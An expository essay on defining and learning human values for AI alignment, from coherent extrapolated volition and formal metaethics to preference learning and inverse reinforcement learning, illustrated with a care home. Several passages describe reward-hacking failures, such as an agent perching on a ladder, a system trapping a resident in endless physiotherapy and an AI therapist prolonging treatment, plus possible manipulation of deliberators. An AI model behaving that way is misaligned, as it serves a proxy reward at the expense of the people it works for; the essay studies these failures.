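Christiano's definition starts from one person. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had proposed starting from everyone. "Volition" here means what someone would want under better conditions, which can differ from what they ask for. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in this sense Fred wants box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and met several further conditions:

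- Knew more: Fred would choose box B after learning where the diamond was.
- Thought faster: someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would prefer a much simpler one after another week's thought.
- Were more the people we wished we were: Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the decision, so Fred's volition doesn't include it.
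- Had grown up farther together: the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another, instead of imagining each person alone in a padded cell.

The result counts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the present person. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

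Almost none of this is mathematics. Yudkowsky calls the step that turns knowledge of Fred's brain into Fred's volition "the dynamic", and describes it as doing "something complicated". He gives no formulas for spread, muddle or distance, and calls all three ad hoc. The essay is therefore a list of requirements for a definition. He planned for the first version to be only good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer to it, and then to replace itself with that procedure.

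The premise that connects people's verdicts with goodness still needs a defence. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* argues that what is right is what a person's extrapolated volition would favour, and compares this to counting. Six apples on a table are six even though nothing labels them "6", and they remain six if someone miscounts them or takes a pill that changes how many they see. Likewise, a pill that makes murder seem right doesn't make it right. On this theory, "right" refers to the result of a complicated logical function, which the speaker's mind picks out before taking the pill and which people can only approximate.

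The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that if goodness were the same as some other property, it would make no sense to ask whether that property is good. By this argument, goodness can't be the same as extrapolated volition, because one can sensibly ask whether extrapolated volition is good. Arbital replies that an identity can be true without being obvious. This seems right, since people could also sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. The analogy with apples is weak in a different respect, because everyone who counts apples is trying to compute the same function, whereas the theory fixes a separate function for each person at each moment. If two residents' functions give different answers, the residents mean different things by "right", and neither is mistaken.

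### Ku's formal proposal

June Ku tried to write the part that Yudkowsky had left as "something complicated". *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents the result, a machine's goal written as a computer program in a language based on set theory. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the steps.

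The program first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain carries out. For example, a pocket calculator carries out addition because its circuits turn the input 2 + 3 into 5, the same result as doing the sum on paper. Ku requires a similar match between brain states and the steps of a decision algorithm. Many algorithms might match, so the program prefers one that describes the brain's behaviour compactly, has coherent beliefs and acts sensibly on its goals.

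This algorithm includes the standards a person uses to decide what to value. The program then simulates every way the person might develop and combines the resulting utility functions. A future version of the person gets more weight if it is likely, has followed the person's own standards well, and hasn't changed its values for unrelated reasons such as bias or random noise. Finally, the program translates everyone's values into claims about the same world and combines them using a social welfare function, a rule for forming one ranking out of many.

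Ku has specified far more than Yudkowsky did. The only part Ku knew to be uncomputable was Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace. Still, no existing computer can run the whole program, and automated tests covered only about 42 per cent of its procedures, generally the easier ones. The program also takes as given an account of what the world contains. A reader noticed that the social welfare function only put outcomes in order, so it couldn't guide decisions under risk. Ku agreed that people's utility functions would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

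### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong's programme stays much closer to people as they are. It aims to construct an adequate utility function for one person at about one time, not for whoever they would become after centuries of reflection. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, such as preferring to be rich instead of poor. Armstrong looks for them in mental models because behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what a person prefers.

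Researchers would find these preferences by asking short questions that don't put the person in an unusual frame of mind. *Simple and Composite Partial Preferences* gives "I don't like getting punched" as an example of a simple preference. It contrasts this with the question of whether ten firefighters should rescue a relic from the burning Notre-Dame if there is a 10 per cent chance they will all die. Most people need a chain of reasoning that involves several preferences to answer that.

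The original plan was to extend each partial preference to all possible worlds, give it a weight for how strongly the person holds it, and add the results. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would then raise or lower the weights. *Toy Model Piece 5* reports that the adding step fails, and a similar problem is easy to construct in the care home. A resident prefers the garden to the cinema, the cinema to bingo, and the cinema to television, all equally strongly. Each preference gives half a point to the better option and takes half a point from the worse one. The totals are:

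- garden: ½
- cinema: −½ + ½ + ½ = ½
- bingo: −½
- television: −½.

The garden and the cinema tie, although the resident prefers the garden in the only direct comparison. The cinema gained points only because it was also compared with two dull alternatives, bingo and television. Asking the resident to compare the garden with those two as well would fix this case. So would choosing scores that fit the comparisons, such as 2 for the garden, 1 for the cinema and 0 for the others. The fault is therefore in adding up points, not in the resident's preferences.

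*Full Toy Model for Preference Learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and notes that working through the example suggested there may be a cleaner way to combine them. The two larger tasks that remain are to find the mental models in a brain and work out what they refer to, and then to extend the preferences to situations the person has never imagined. One critic values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any. The critic doubted that standard machine learning could extend that preference to every possible world, and Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet.

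| Proposal | Whose values it starts from | What is specified | What is still a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One person | The setting, and a rule for getting the person from brain data | The data, and an assurance that the rule picks out the person |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone alive | Conditions the procedure should meet | The procedure |
| Ku | Every adult in the model | Most of the procedure, in code | The causal model of the world and its brains, and the ranking of gambles |
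| Armstrong | One person at one time | The order of the steps, tried on simple imaginary agents | Reading preferences from a brain and extending them to unfamiliar worlds |

### Whether the deliberator would stay sane

A reader of Christiano's proposal imagined spending the rest of their life in a box, working on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. After ten years, the person in the box might be mentally ill, or resentful enough to give the wrong answer out of spite. The reply is that the person in T has unlimited computing power and can arrange a pleasant life with plenty of company.

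That answers the worry about boredom but makes others worse. Someone who can simulate anything may prefer entertainment to moral philosophy and put the work off indefinitely. Christiano pointed out that the person would soon realise the situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. The person would also have to assemble the first community without letting anyone's values drift, which is hard for one beginner. And if people's considered values turn out to be selfish, the deliberators might direct the machine to serve their own interests instead of those of the people outside.

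In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI* (2021), Ku compares the method presented there with simulating whole people. Simulating a whole person means simulating their biases along with their moral reasoning. The simulated people might stagnate, go subtly insane, or gradually become people whose values no longer reflect the originals'. Ku's method is supposed to follow only the changes that come from a person's own standards for reasoning, and it gives less weight to versions that have drifted for other reasons.

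This is an advantage if the standards can be separated from the biases. But separating them depends on Ku's theory of what values are, and a reader in the same discussion preferred Christiano's version because it assumes less about the nature of morality. If Ku's theory is wrong, the program will extrapolate the wrong part of the mind. A community of simulated philosophers could at least notice a mistake in its own theory. Ku hopes the program will check and correct its theory too, but doesn't claim that it already does.

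Christiano has since moved towards real deliberation. In this version, a machine keeps actual people safe while they work out what they want, and afterwards they score what it did. To measure drift, people say how much of what they value would be lost if they turned into the person they actually became an hour later. The objective multiplies the fractions that remain by the final score. In an invented example, if each hour preserves 99.999 per cent of what matters, about 42 per cent is left after ten years, compared with 92 per cent if each hour preserves 99.9999 per cent. A single hour in which the machine replaced someone with a puppet would score about zero, which would keep the whole product near zero however well later hours went.

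This version doesn't need a mathematical model of anyone's brain. The disadvantage is that the machine now operates alongside the people whose favourable verdict is its objective, so someone has to be able to detect subtle manipulation. In the 2012 version, the machine couldn't reach the deliberators unless they chose to simulate it.

### Small choices at the start

Anyone simulating a person has to decide which parts of the person to include and how long to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so it might be better to leave hunger out, but knowing hunger is also part of what makes people care about others who are hungry. Some people think best while walking or lying face down on a couch, which would mean modelling their legs or the couch. The essay argues that these seemingly technical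 decisions are moral ones, and that people have much better intuitions about right and wrong than about how many centuries a simulated person should think.

Yudkowsky's proposal has the same difficulty. He acknowledges that different satisfactory starting definitions might settle on different final ones, each good by its own standard. The order of the steps may also matter. *CEV: Coherence Versus Extrapolation* argues that people agree more about everyday matters than about distant ideals, so extrapolating them towards the people they wish they were will make them disagree more. For example, two residents' families may agree that everyone should have a hot lunch, while one hopes to become more devout and the other to leave religion behind. The paper suggests finding what humanity's present wishes have in common and extrapolating only that.

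The details of the procedure won't matter if everyone who thinks for long enough reaches the same answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers such convergence possible, but not certain enough to risk the future on.

Each of these definitions is exact, but their sensitivity to details means that there are many to choose from. Choosing one is partly a moral decision, as choosing ε was in Atkinson's formula. A designer who doesn't want to rely on a single version can use several, as with the set of utility functions for incomparable goods. In different versions, the trusted carer might reflect for ten years or a thousand, alone or in company. All the versions would presumably rank the locked bedrooms last, and the system could act on that. If they disagreed about the solitary walk, the system would ask the resident. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from the measure of spread,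 and it is useful as long as the versions agree often enough.

### The hash objection

Christiano's argument depends on the machine being able to work out roughly what U would favour. A critic in the online discussion of the proposal showed that an exact definition doesn't guarantee this. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that is easy to compute, but recovering the file from the string is practically impossible. Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition with its hash, and add an instruction to begin by searching all possible files for the one with that hash. If the hash is long enough that no other file matches, the new definition picks out the same H, and therefore the same number.

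The designers still know that U would condemn torture, because they know whose brain they scanned. A machine that has only the formula can't infer this, or anything else about the person, unless it can break the hash. So we can't safely assume that the machine can follow all the reasoning that people can. The original definition is less extreme, since it gives the machine readable brain data. But the critic doubted that a machine with realistic computing power could turn the raw data into a usable model of a person.

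Christiano replied that the machine could do this with people's help. It could notice that people are good at predicting one another and use their models, or it could ask them. The critic answered that the machine needs a usable model of a person before it can draw on human reasoning, and that nobody knows how to phrase the questions because nobody can state "torture" in the terms of the formula.

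The objection succeeds against a machine that has only the formula, but it is weaker against one that can also find out where the formula came from. If the machine learns that the designers computed the string from a scan of a certain carer's brain, everything it knows about that carer becomes evidence about U. The machine would have to treat ordinary observations as evidence about a mathematical fact, and Christiano expressed doubts about whether a machine built on the available theories of rational agents would do this correctly.

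How much the machine can infer also affects what it does in the meantime. A machine that knows almost nothing about U may try to learn more by computing U directly, which could take all the resources on Earth, including those that people need to live. Such a machine may also be unable to infer that the deliberators would object, so we can't rely on that inference to stop it.

### Ngo's argument that morality is indefinable

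The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that there is a precise answer for any procedure to find. He claims that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices as people want.

Part of the argument is that moral intuitions evolved in response to the situations people's ancestors faced, under many conflicting pressures, so there is no reason to expect principles based on them to give consistent answers on a much larger scale. For example, most people think that killing a child is terrible and that not having one is fine, but they also think that human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened only because nobody had children. Ngo adds that ordinary concepts have no precise boundaries. No exact line separates tables from desks, and it seems unlikely that anyone will find the precise criteria for a contented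 mind that the care home would need.

McDowell objected that rules can't capture what a good person sees. Ngo's objection also applies to definitions that leave the judging to an improved version of a person. Ngo argues that there is no single idealised version. A frightened resident could become better informed, become less afraid, or spend a century among philosophers, and these changes might produce people with very different moral beliefs. Even if one version were clearly the right one, that ideal self might accept Ngo's argument and give up on a precise theory too. Ngo thinks people may have to accept theories that leave some important questions unanswered, or that switch principles at an arbitrary point, such as a certain number of lives at stake.

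One reply is that Ngo asks for several virtues, but a formal definition only has to be precise, so it can be enormously long and contain some arbitrary choices. Christiano's U would be a definite number even if every deliberator agreed with Ngo, as long as they eventually submitted one. They might give low scores to clearly bad worlds and treat the rest as equal. But this reply doesn't address the point about idealised versions. If a slightly different set-up would have produced a different number, it is hard to see why this one should count as the value of the world.

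Using a set of idealised versions answers more of the objection because it gives a partial ranking, which is close to what Ngo expects morality to be. But the set still needs a boundary between reasonable and unreasonable versions, and that boundary may be as blurred as the one between tables and desks.

Ngo suspects the underlying disagreement is about whether moral claims are more like facts or tastes. If they are like facts, careful thinkers who start in different places should tend to converge, as mathematicians do. If they are like tastes, an exact theory of the good would be like a principled theory of which foods someone enjoys, and Ngo sees no reason to expect one. The historical evidence is weak either way. Moral opinion has converged on some questions, such as slavery, but the people involved were reading and persuading one another, so nobody knows whether separate groups would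 have reached the same view.

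## Learning the good from people's choices and judgements

Nobody has to settle whether moral claims are more like facts or tastes before studying what people choose. Every day the residents of the care home pick between the garden and the cinema, and carers judge which of two plans for the week is better. Value learning estimates what people value from evidence of this kind. It has three steps:

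1. Collect choices or judgements.
2. Assume a model of how values produce them, including how people make mistakes.
3. Find the function that makes the collected choices most probable under that model.

Like the weights of a face-recognition network, the resulting function is exact and finite, and nobody had to write it by hand. Whether it measures anything people care about depends mostly on the second step.

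### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option x has a score u(x), and the probability that someone chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)).

The probability is one half if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if x scores 1 point more than y, and 95 per cent if x scores 3 points more.

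Suppose a resident has three possible outings and chooses between each pair 30 times in a year. The best-fitting scores are 0.52 for the garden, 0 for the cinema and −0.52 for bingo.

| Comparison | Actual choices out of 30 | Choices the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Garden over cinema | 20 | 18.8 |
| Cinema over bingo | 20 | 18.8 |
| Garden over bingo | 21 | 22.2 |

The predictions are slightly off in each row, but the total for each outing is right. For example, the resident chose the garden 41 times, and 18.8 + 22.2 = 41. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the predictions. The model also accounts for the alternatives to each outing, so it avoids the fault in Armstrong's original plan, where the cinema gained points just by being compared with duller options.

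The size of a gap measures how consistently the resident chooses one option over another, not how much better that option is. Someone who takes milk in their tea on 29 mornings out of 30 would get a gap of 3.4 between tea with milk and tea without. That is over six times the gap between the garden and the cinema, even if the garden matters far more to them than the milk does. (If they took milk every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, so researchers often add a penalty for large scores.) A scale built from gambles, like the one for the resident with the broken hip, doesn't have this problem.

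With more than two options, researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility. If β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more reliably. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning. For a sequence of actions, U can be the sum of the rewards for each step. AI companies have used the same mathematics to train chatbots. They asked people which of two answers was better, fitted a reward function to their judgements, and trained the chatbot to score highly on it.

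### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that does well under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists had independently developed closely related mathematics for estimating people's preferences from their decisions over time.

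A designer could train a machine to copy what people do instead of giving it a reward function, but copying gives little guidance when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, past behaviour didn't show directly what Danes would do under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

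The care home also needs predictions of this kind. If it replaces the garden steps with a ramp, a system that copies last year's behaviour will predict that residents with walking frames will stay indoors, while one that has learned that they like fresh air and fear the steps will predict that they will go out.

### One behaviour, three explanations

Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires an assumption about how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such an assumption, behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

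Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). They assume the observer knows this policy completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation can't help.

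Take a resident who walks in the garden on dry afternoons and watches television on wet ones. Let R give 1 point to whatever the resident does in each kind of weather and 0 to the alternative. Three explanations then fit equally well:

| Explanation | Points on a dry day | How the resident chooses | Choice on a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good planner with reward R | Garden 1, television 0 | Takes the option with the most points | Garden |
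| A planner that always does the worst, with reward −R | Garden −1, television 0 | Takes the option with the fewest points | Garden |
| Fixed habits and no preferences | Garden 0, television 0 | Follows the rule "garden if dry, television if wet" | Garden |

A system that accepted the first explanation would keep the garden open on dry days. One that accepted the second would lock it to protect residents from their own perverse choices, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do either.

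The fixed-habits planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is, so observing behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the system chooses, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

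### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. All three explanations in the table come close to this minimum. The third is the policy with a blank reward function attached. One of the other two adds a line that gives a point for following the policy and a line that picks the highest score, while the other takes a point away and picks the lowest score.

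A sensible explanation might be that the resident enjoys fresh air, fears falling and exaggerates the danger for a week after a neighbour falls. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are longer because they have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine which part of such behaviour is a mistake, and people from different cultures often judge the same behaviour differently. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, since nobody has an exact definition of a sensible explanation.

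The problem of reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the sensible planner and the sensible reward function leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few symbols to the program. A preference for simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule out the reversed one. Under the usual weighting, ten extra bits make an explanation 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times less likely, but the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic instruction is to find the lowest score, the reversed explanation could be the shorter one. Simplicity also doesn't rule out the fixed-habits explanation, which may be shorter than the sensible one by far more than ten bits.

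Armstrong and Mindermann also consider two possible fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three simple explanations, but it probably allows others that are no more sensible, such as one in which half of a person's behaviour is habit and the other half is perfect planning.

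### Assumptions that do help

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that can't be learned from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and researchers have proposed several.

The Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann models assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the planner that always chooses the worst option, but it treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that someone makes every day looks like a preference. If a resident watches television every afternoon because they forget that the garden door is open, the fitted scores will rank television above the garden. More flexible rewards don't always help. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware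 inverse planning* (2025) describes a simple simulated road on which rewards alone could not account for a driver who failed to notice some of the obstacles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming resource rationality, which means that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Someone who buys the first kettle they see may think a better one isn't worth another hour of shopping. This assumption also excludes the planner that always chooses the worst option, and it gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. It is a generous reading of human behaviour, though, and someone still has to decide how much thinking a resident with dementia could have done.

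Another option is to learn how people make mistakes from cases where their goal is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, without specifying how the behaviour arose. It did almost as well as possible on an existing test with flawed behaviour, and on simulated robot tasks it recovered rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method needs training examples with known goals, and later behaviour has to resemble them. A care home could ask volunteers to find the library and record where they get lost, but it can't create similar examples for a good old age, because it can't assign someone a view of what that is.

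Observers might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to charm him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, an observer could tell them apart by checking whether her code estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it bet when those chances were high or low. But the observer would need to know what each part of the code represented, and nobody has worked that out for the parts of a brain.

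### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much these assumptions matter depends on what the learned function is for. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* uses "ambitious" for the attempt to learn a complete utility function that captures what people care about. A machine that maximised this function could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Copying people can't achieve this, because even a perfect copy would make the same mistakes.

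The essay treats ambitious value learning as a way to define what a machine should do, so it ignores practical limits. Researchers may, for instance, imagine placing a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and recording what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even with all this evidence, researchers would need a model of human mistakes.

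In the discussion of the essay, one reader objects that someone with different memories would be a different person with different values. The reader suggests that the machine first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, and then learn the full utility function only from lives lived that way. The author replies that this proposal also contains a model of mistakes, because it assumes that people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. That assumption could be false, but it is more believable than assuming that people are right about everything they do.

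Narrow value learning aims to learn only enough for one task. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Google researchers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing a route. The recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

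A route planner can succeed without knowing why anyone is travelling. It only needs to model human mistakes well enough to choose roads, and a traveller who dislikes a suggestion can ignore it. The care-home system could similarly learn when each resident likes breakfast and how warm they want their room. If it gets the temperature wrong, the resident is cold for a morning and complains.

However, learning many narrow functions doesn't produce an ambitious one. When a warmer bedroom means less money for outings, someone has to weigh the two, and the separate functions for temperature and outings provide no common scale. A designer can leave that decision to people, which limits both what the system does and the harm from a bad estimate.

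### Incomparable options in the data

Standard methods usually ask people to pick one of two options, or at most let them call the two equal, which hides incomparability. Suppose a carer compares three of the mornings used earlier, two with walks and one indoors, judging each pair 30 times. The carer picks the morning indoors over each walk 15 times, but picks the longer walk over the shorter one 27 times.

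The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this pattern, because if each walk has the same score as the morning indoors, the walks must also have the same score as each other. The best fit gives the longer walk a score of 0.58, staying indoors 0 and the shorter walk −0.58. This ranks the morning indoors between the two walks, though the carer didn't rank it against either. The model therefore predicts that the carer will choose the longer walk over the morning indoors 64 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50.

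A designer will notice the mismatch by comparing the predictions with the original choices, but not from the three scores alone. A better approach is to offer "neither" as an answer from the start and fit a set of utility functions. This matters in practice because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people do have gaps in their preferences.

### Means recorded as ends

Choices also don't show whether someone wants a thing for itself or for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

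Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that rewarding a machine for useful steps along the way can lead to the worst possible result. In the care home, the states could be an ordinary day, a tiring day of physiotherapy and a trip to the seaside, which the resident loves. The resident needs the physiotherapy before each trip. On any ordinary day, there is a one-in-50 chance that a place on the next trip comes up, and physiotherapy follows.

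| Kind of day | True reward | Learned reward | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | Usually another ordinary day, sometimes physiotherapy |
| Physiotherapy | −1 | 5 | The seaside, or more physiotherapy if the system so decides |
| Seaside | 100 | 100 | An ordinary day |

The learned reward for physiotherapy is positive because carers choose it over an ordinary day, knowing it leads to the seaside. A full cycle averages 52 days and earns a true reward of 99, or about 1.9 a day. Under the learned rewards, the cycle earns 105, or about 2 a day, but endless physiotherapy earns 5 a day. The system therefore never lets the resident leave for the seaside. Its policy earns a true average of −1 a day, the lowest any policy can get.

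Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if the final reward is large and rare enough. They also show how a standard method produces the confusion. It occurs when people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, but the model represents their comparisons as depending only on the immediate reward. With unlimited data, the learned reward for each state then equals the value people expect to follow from it, up to a constant.

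Something similar happened when Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play video games using reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect the same risk with an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist washing for perhaps a minute, so a reward function learned from their sessions might value one-minute successes. A cured patient would stop coming, so the AI could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

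The general theorem covers only the three-state example, and the problem seems to arise only when the thing people really want is hard to repeat and a useful but unpleasant step towards it is easy to repeat. People can have a good lunch every day, so a system that arranges meals is less exposed to the problem than one that arranges rehabilitation. Researchers can also change the model to include what people expect to happen later, but they then have to estimate those expectations.

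### Extending values to new situations

Most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Few people have had the chance to demonstrate this preference, yet anyone can predict it in a complete stranger, because scorpions threaten health and people value health. De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could likewise infer some values from others, using the formula

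V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to expected value by changing the probability of x. Suppose a resident values catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes a vaccination cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so even if r is zero, the vaccination is worth 6 to the resident, though it would be worth nothing to someone already immune.

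Unlike a plain utility function, which would record only the 6, the formula also records the reason. This keeps means separate from ends, as Alice's assistant needed. The formula also adjusts when the facts change, for instance if a new strain makes the vaccine useless.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, since they have a structure that makes them predictable. De Font-Reaulx argues for this without testing a working system, and the conclusion seems too strong. The formula reduces the number of values a machine has to learn separately, but it still needs r for everything people value for its own sake, and Frankena's list of such things was long. Scorpions are an easy case because nearly every basic value counts against them. The solitary walk is harder because it helps one basic value and threatens another. People may also want something because of a false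 belief. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if they would stop if they knew the risks, and leaves the question open.

### Learning the values of different groups

A single set of scores can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the residents weight health at 30 per cent and half at 70 per cent, with the remaining weight on freedom. With the scores used earlier, the first half prefer the solitary walk and the second half prefer the morning indoors. If the system pools their choices, the two options look tied, although hardly anyone is indifferent between them.

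In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to group people by how much weight they give to different values, assuming that people largely agree on what each value means. Each person compares pairs of behaviours once for each value and once overall. The algorithm learns one reward function per value from these comparisons, then alternates between assigning people to the group whose weights fit them best and adjusting each group's weights. It also learns a policy for each group.

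They tested the algorithm on simulated people in two small environments. In the first, 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights balanced following professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The algorithm found four or five groups, and on average a group's function agreed with its members on 97 per cent of new comparisons, against 92 per cent for an earlier method. In the second, 28 people with 14 sets of weights judged a car on safety, comfort and how quickly it reached its destination. The algorithm used only four to six groups, and agreement was 91 per cent, against 89 per cent for the earlier method.

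These are good results for an easy version of the problem, because the simulated people agreed on what each value meant and combined values by weighted sums. Real residents may disagree about what freedom is. For one it may mean an unlocked door, and for another not having to ask for help. Different weights on a single measure of freedom can't represent this disagreement. People can also answer that they are indifferent between options, but not that the options are incomparable.

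### Refining values over time

People sometimes discover what they want only when they look at their options more closely. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) give the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Each sees a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange to suit both.

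London and Mohseni prove that pausing to refine an option has positive expected value under two main conditions. The person's present valuation must equal the average of the valuations they expect to have afterwards, and there must be some chance that the finer options differ in value. Suppose a resident values "an outing" at 5. It could be to the seaside or the shops, and the resident expects one to be worth 8 and the other 2 but doesn't yet know which. A resident who thinks first can choose the one worth 8, instead of getting an unspecified outing worth 5 on average.

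Thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni add a stopping rule. If each round of thought uses time worth 0.5, and successive rounds bring expected gains of 3, 1 and 0.3, the resident should stop after two rounds because the third's expected gain is less than 0.5.

Refinement can also resolve a conflict between values without anyone having to weigh them. The solitary walk scored 4 for health and 9 for freedom, and the morning indoors scored 8 and 5. Suppose the walk's scores are an equal average of two routes. The old steps score 0 for health and 8.5 for freedom, and a level path with a handrail scores 8 and 9.5. The path is as good as staying indoors for health and better for freedom, so it is the better choice whatever the weights. London and Mohseni prove only that refinement may reveal such an option, and in many real conflicts it won't.

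The first condition can fail in a care home. A resident who tends to like outings more than expected could predict that further thought would raise their valuation. The gain is also measured by the person's own later judgement, which could still be mistaken. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat the first fitted scores as final. When a choice is close or difficult, the system can ask what each option involves before it asks for another vote.

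### The critique of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target, even with better data and better models of choice. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as health, beauty and helpfulness. A preference only ranks two options, and people can share a ranking for different reasons. One carer may want the front door locked at night because residents could wander into the road, and another because it makes the shift easier. If the council closes the road to traffic, the first carer will probably change their mind and the second won't. Nobody could predict this difference from a record showing only that both prefer the door locked.

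They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then combines those evaluations as far as the situation allows, and finally decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values on a single scale. For AI systems with a broader role, they recommend standards that suit the role, such as those of a good assistant, agreed on by the people the system affects.

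Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked at how common the reliance on preferences is. They began with four highly cited papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that were centrally about aligning AI with human values. At least two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. They found that:

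- 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values
- 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values
- 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation
- 91 per cent didn't specify which people's values they meant.

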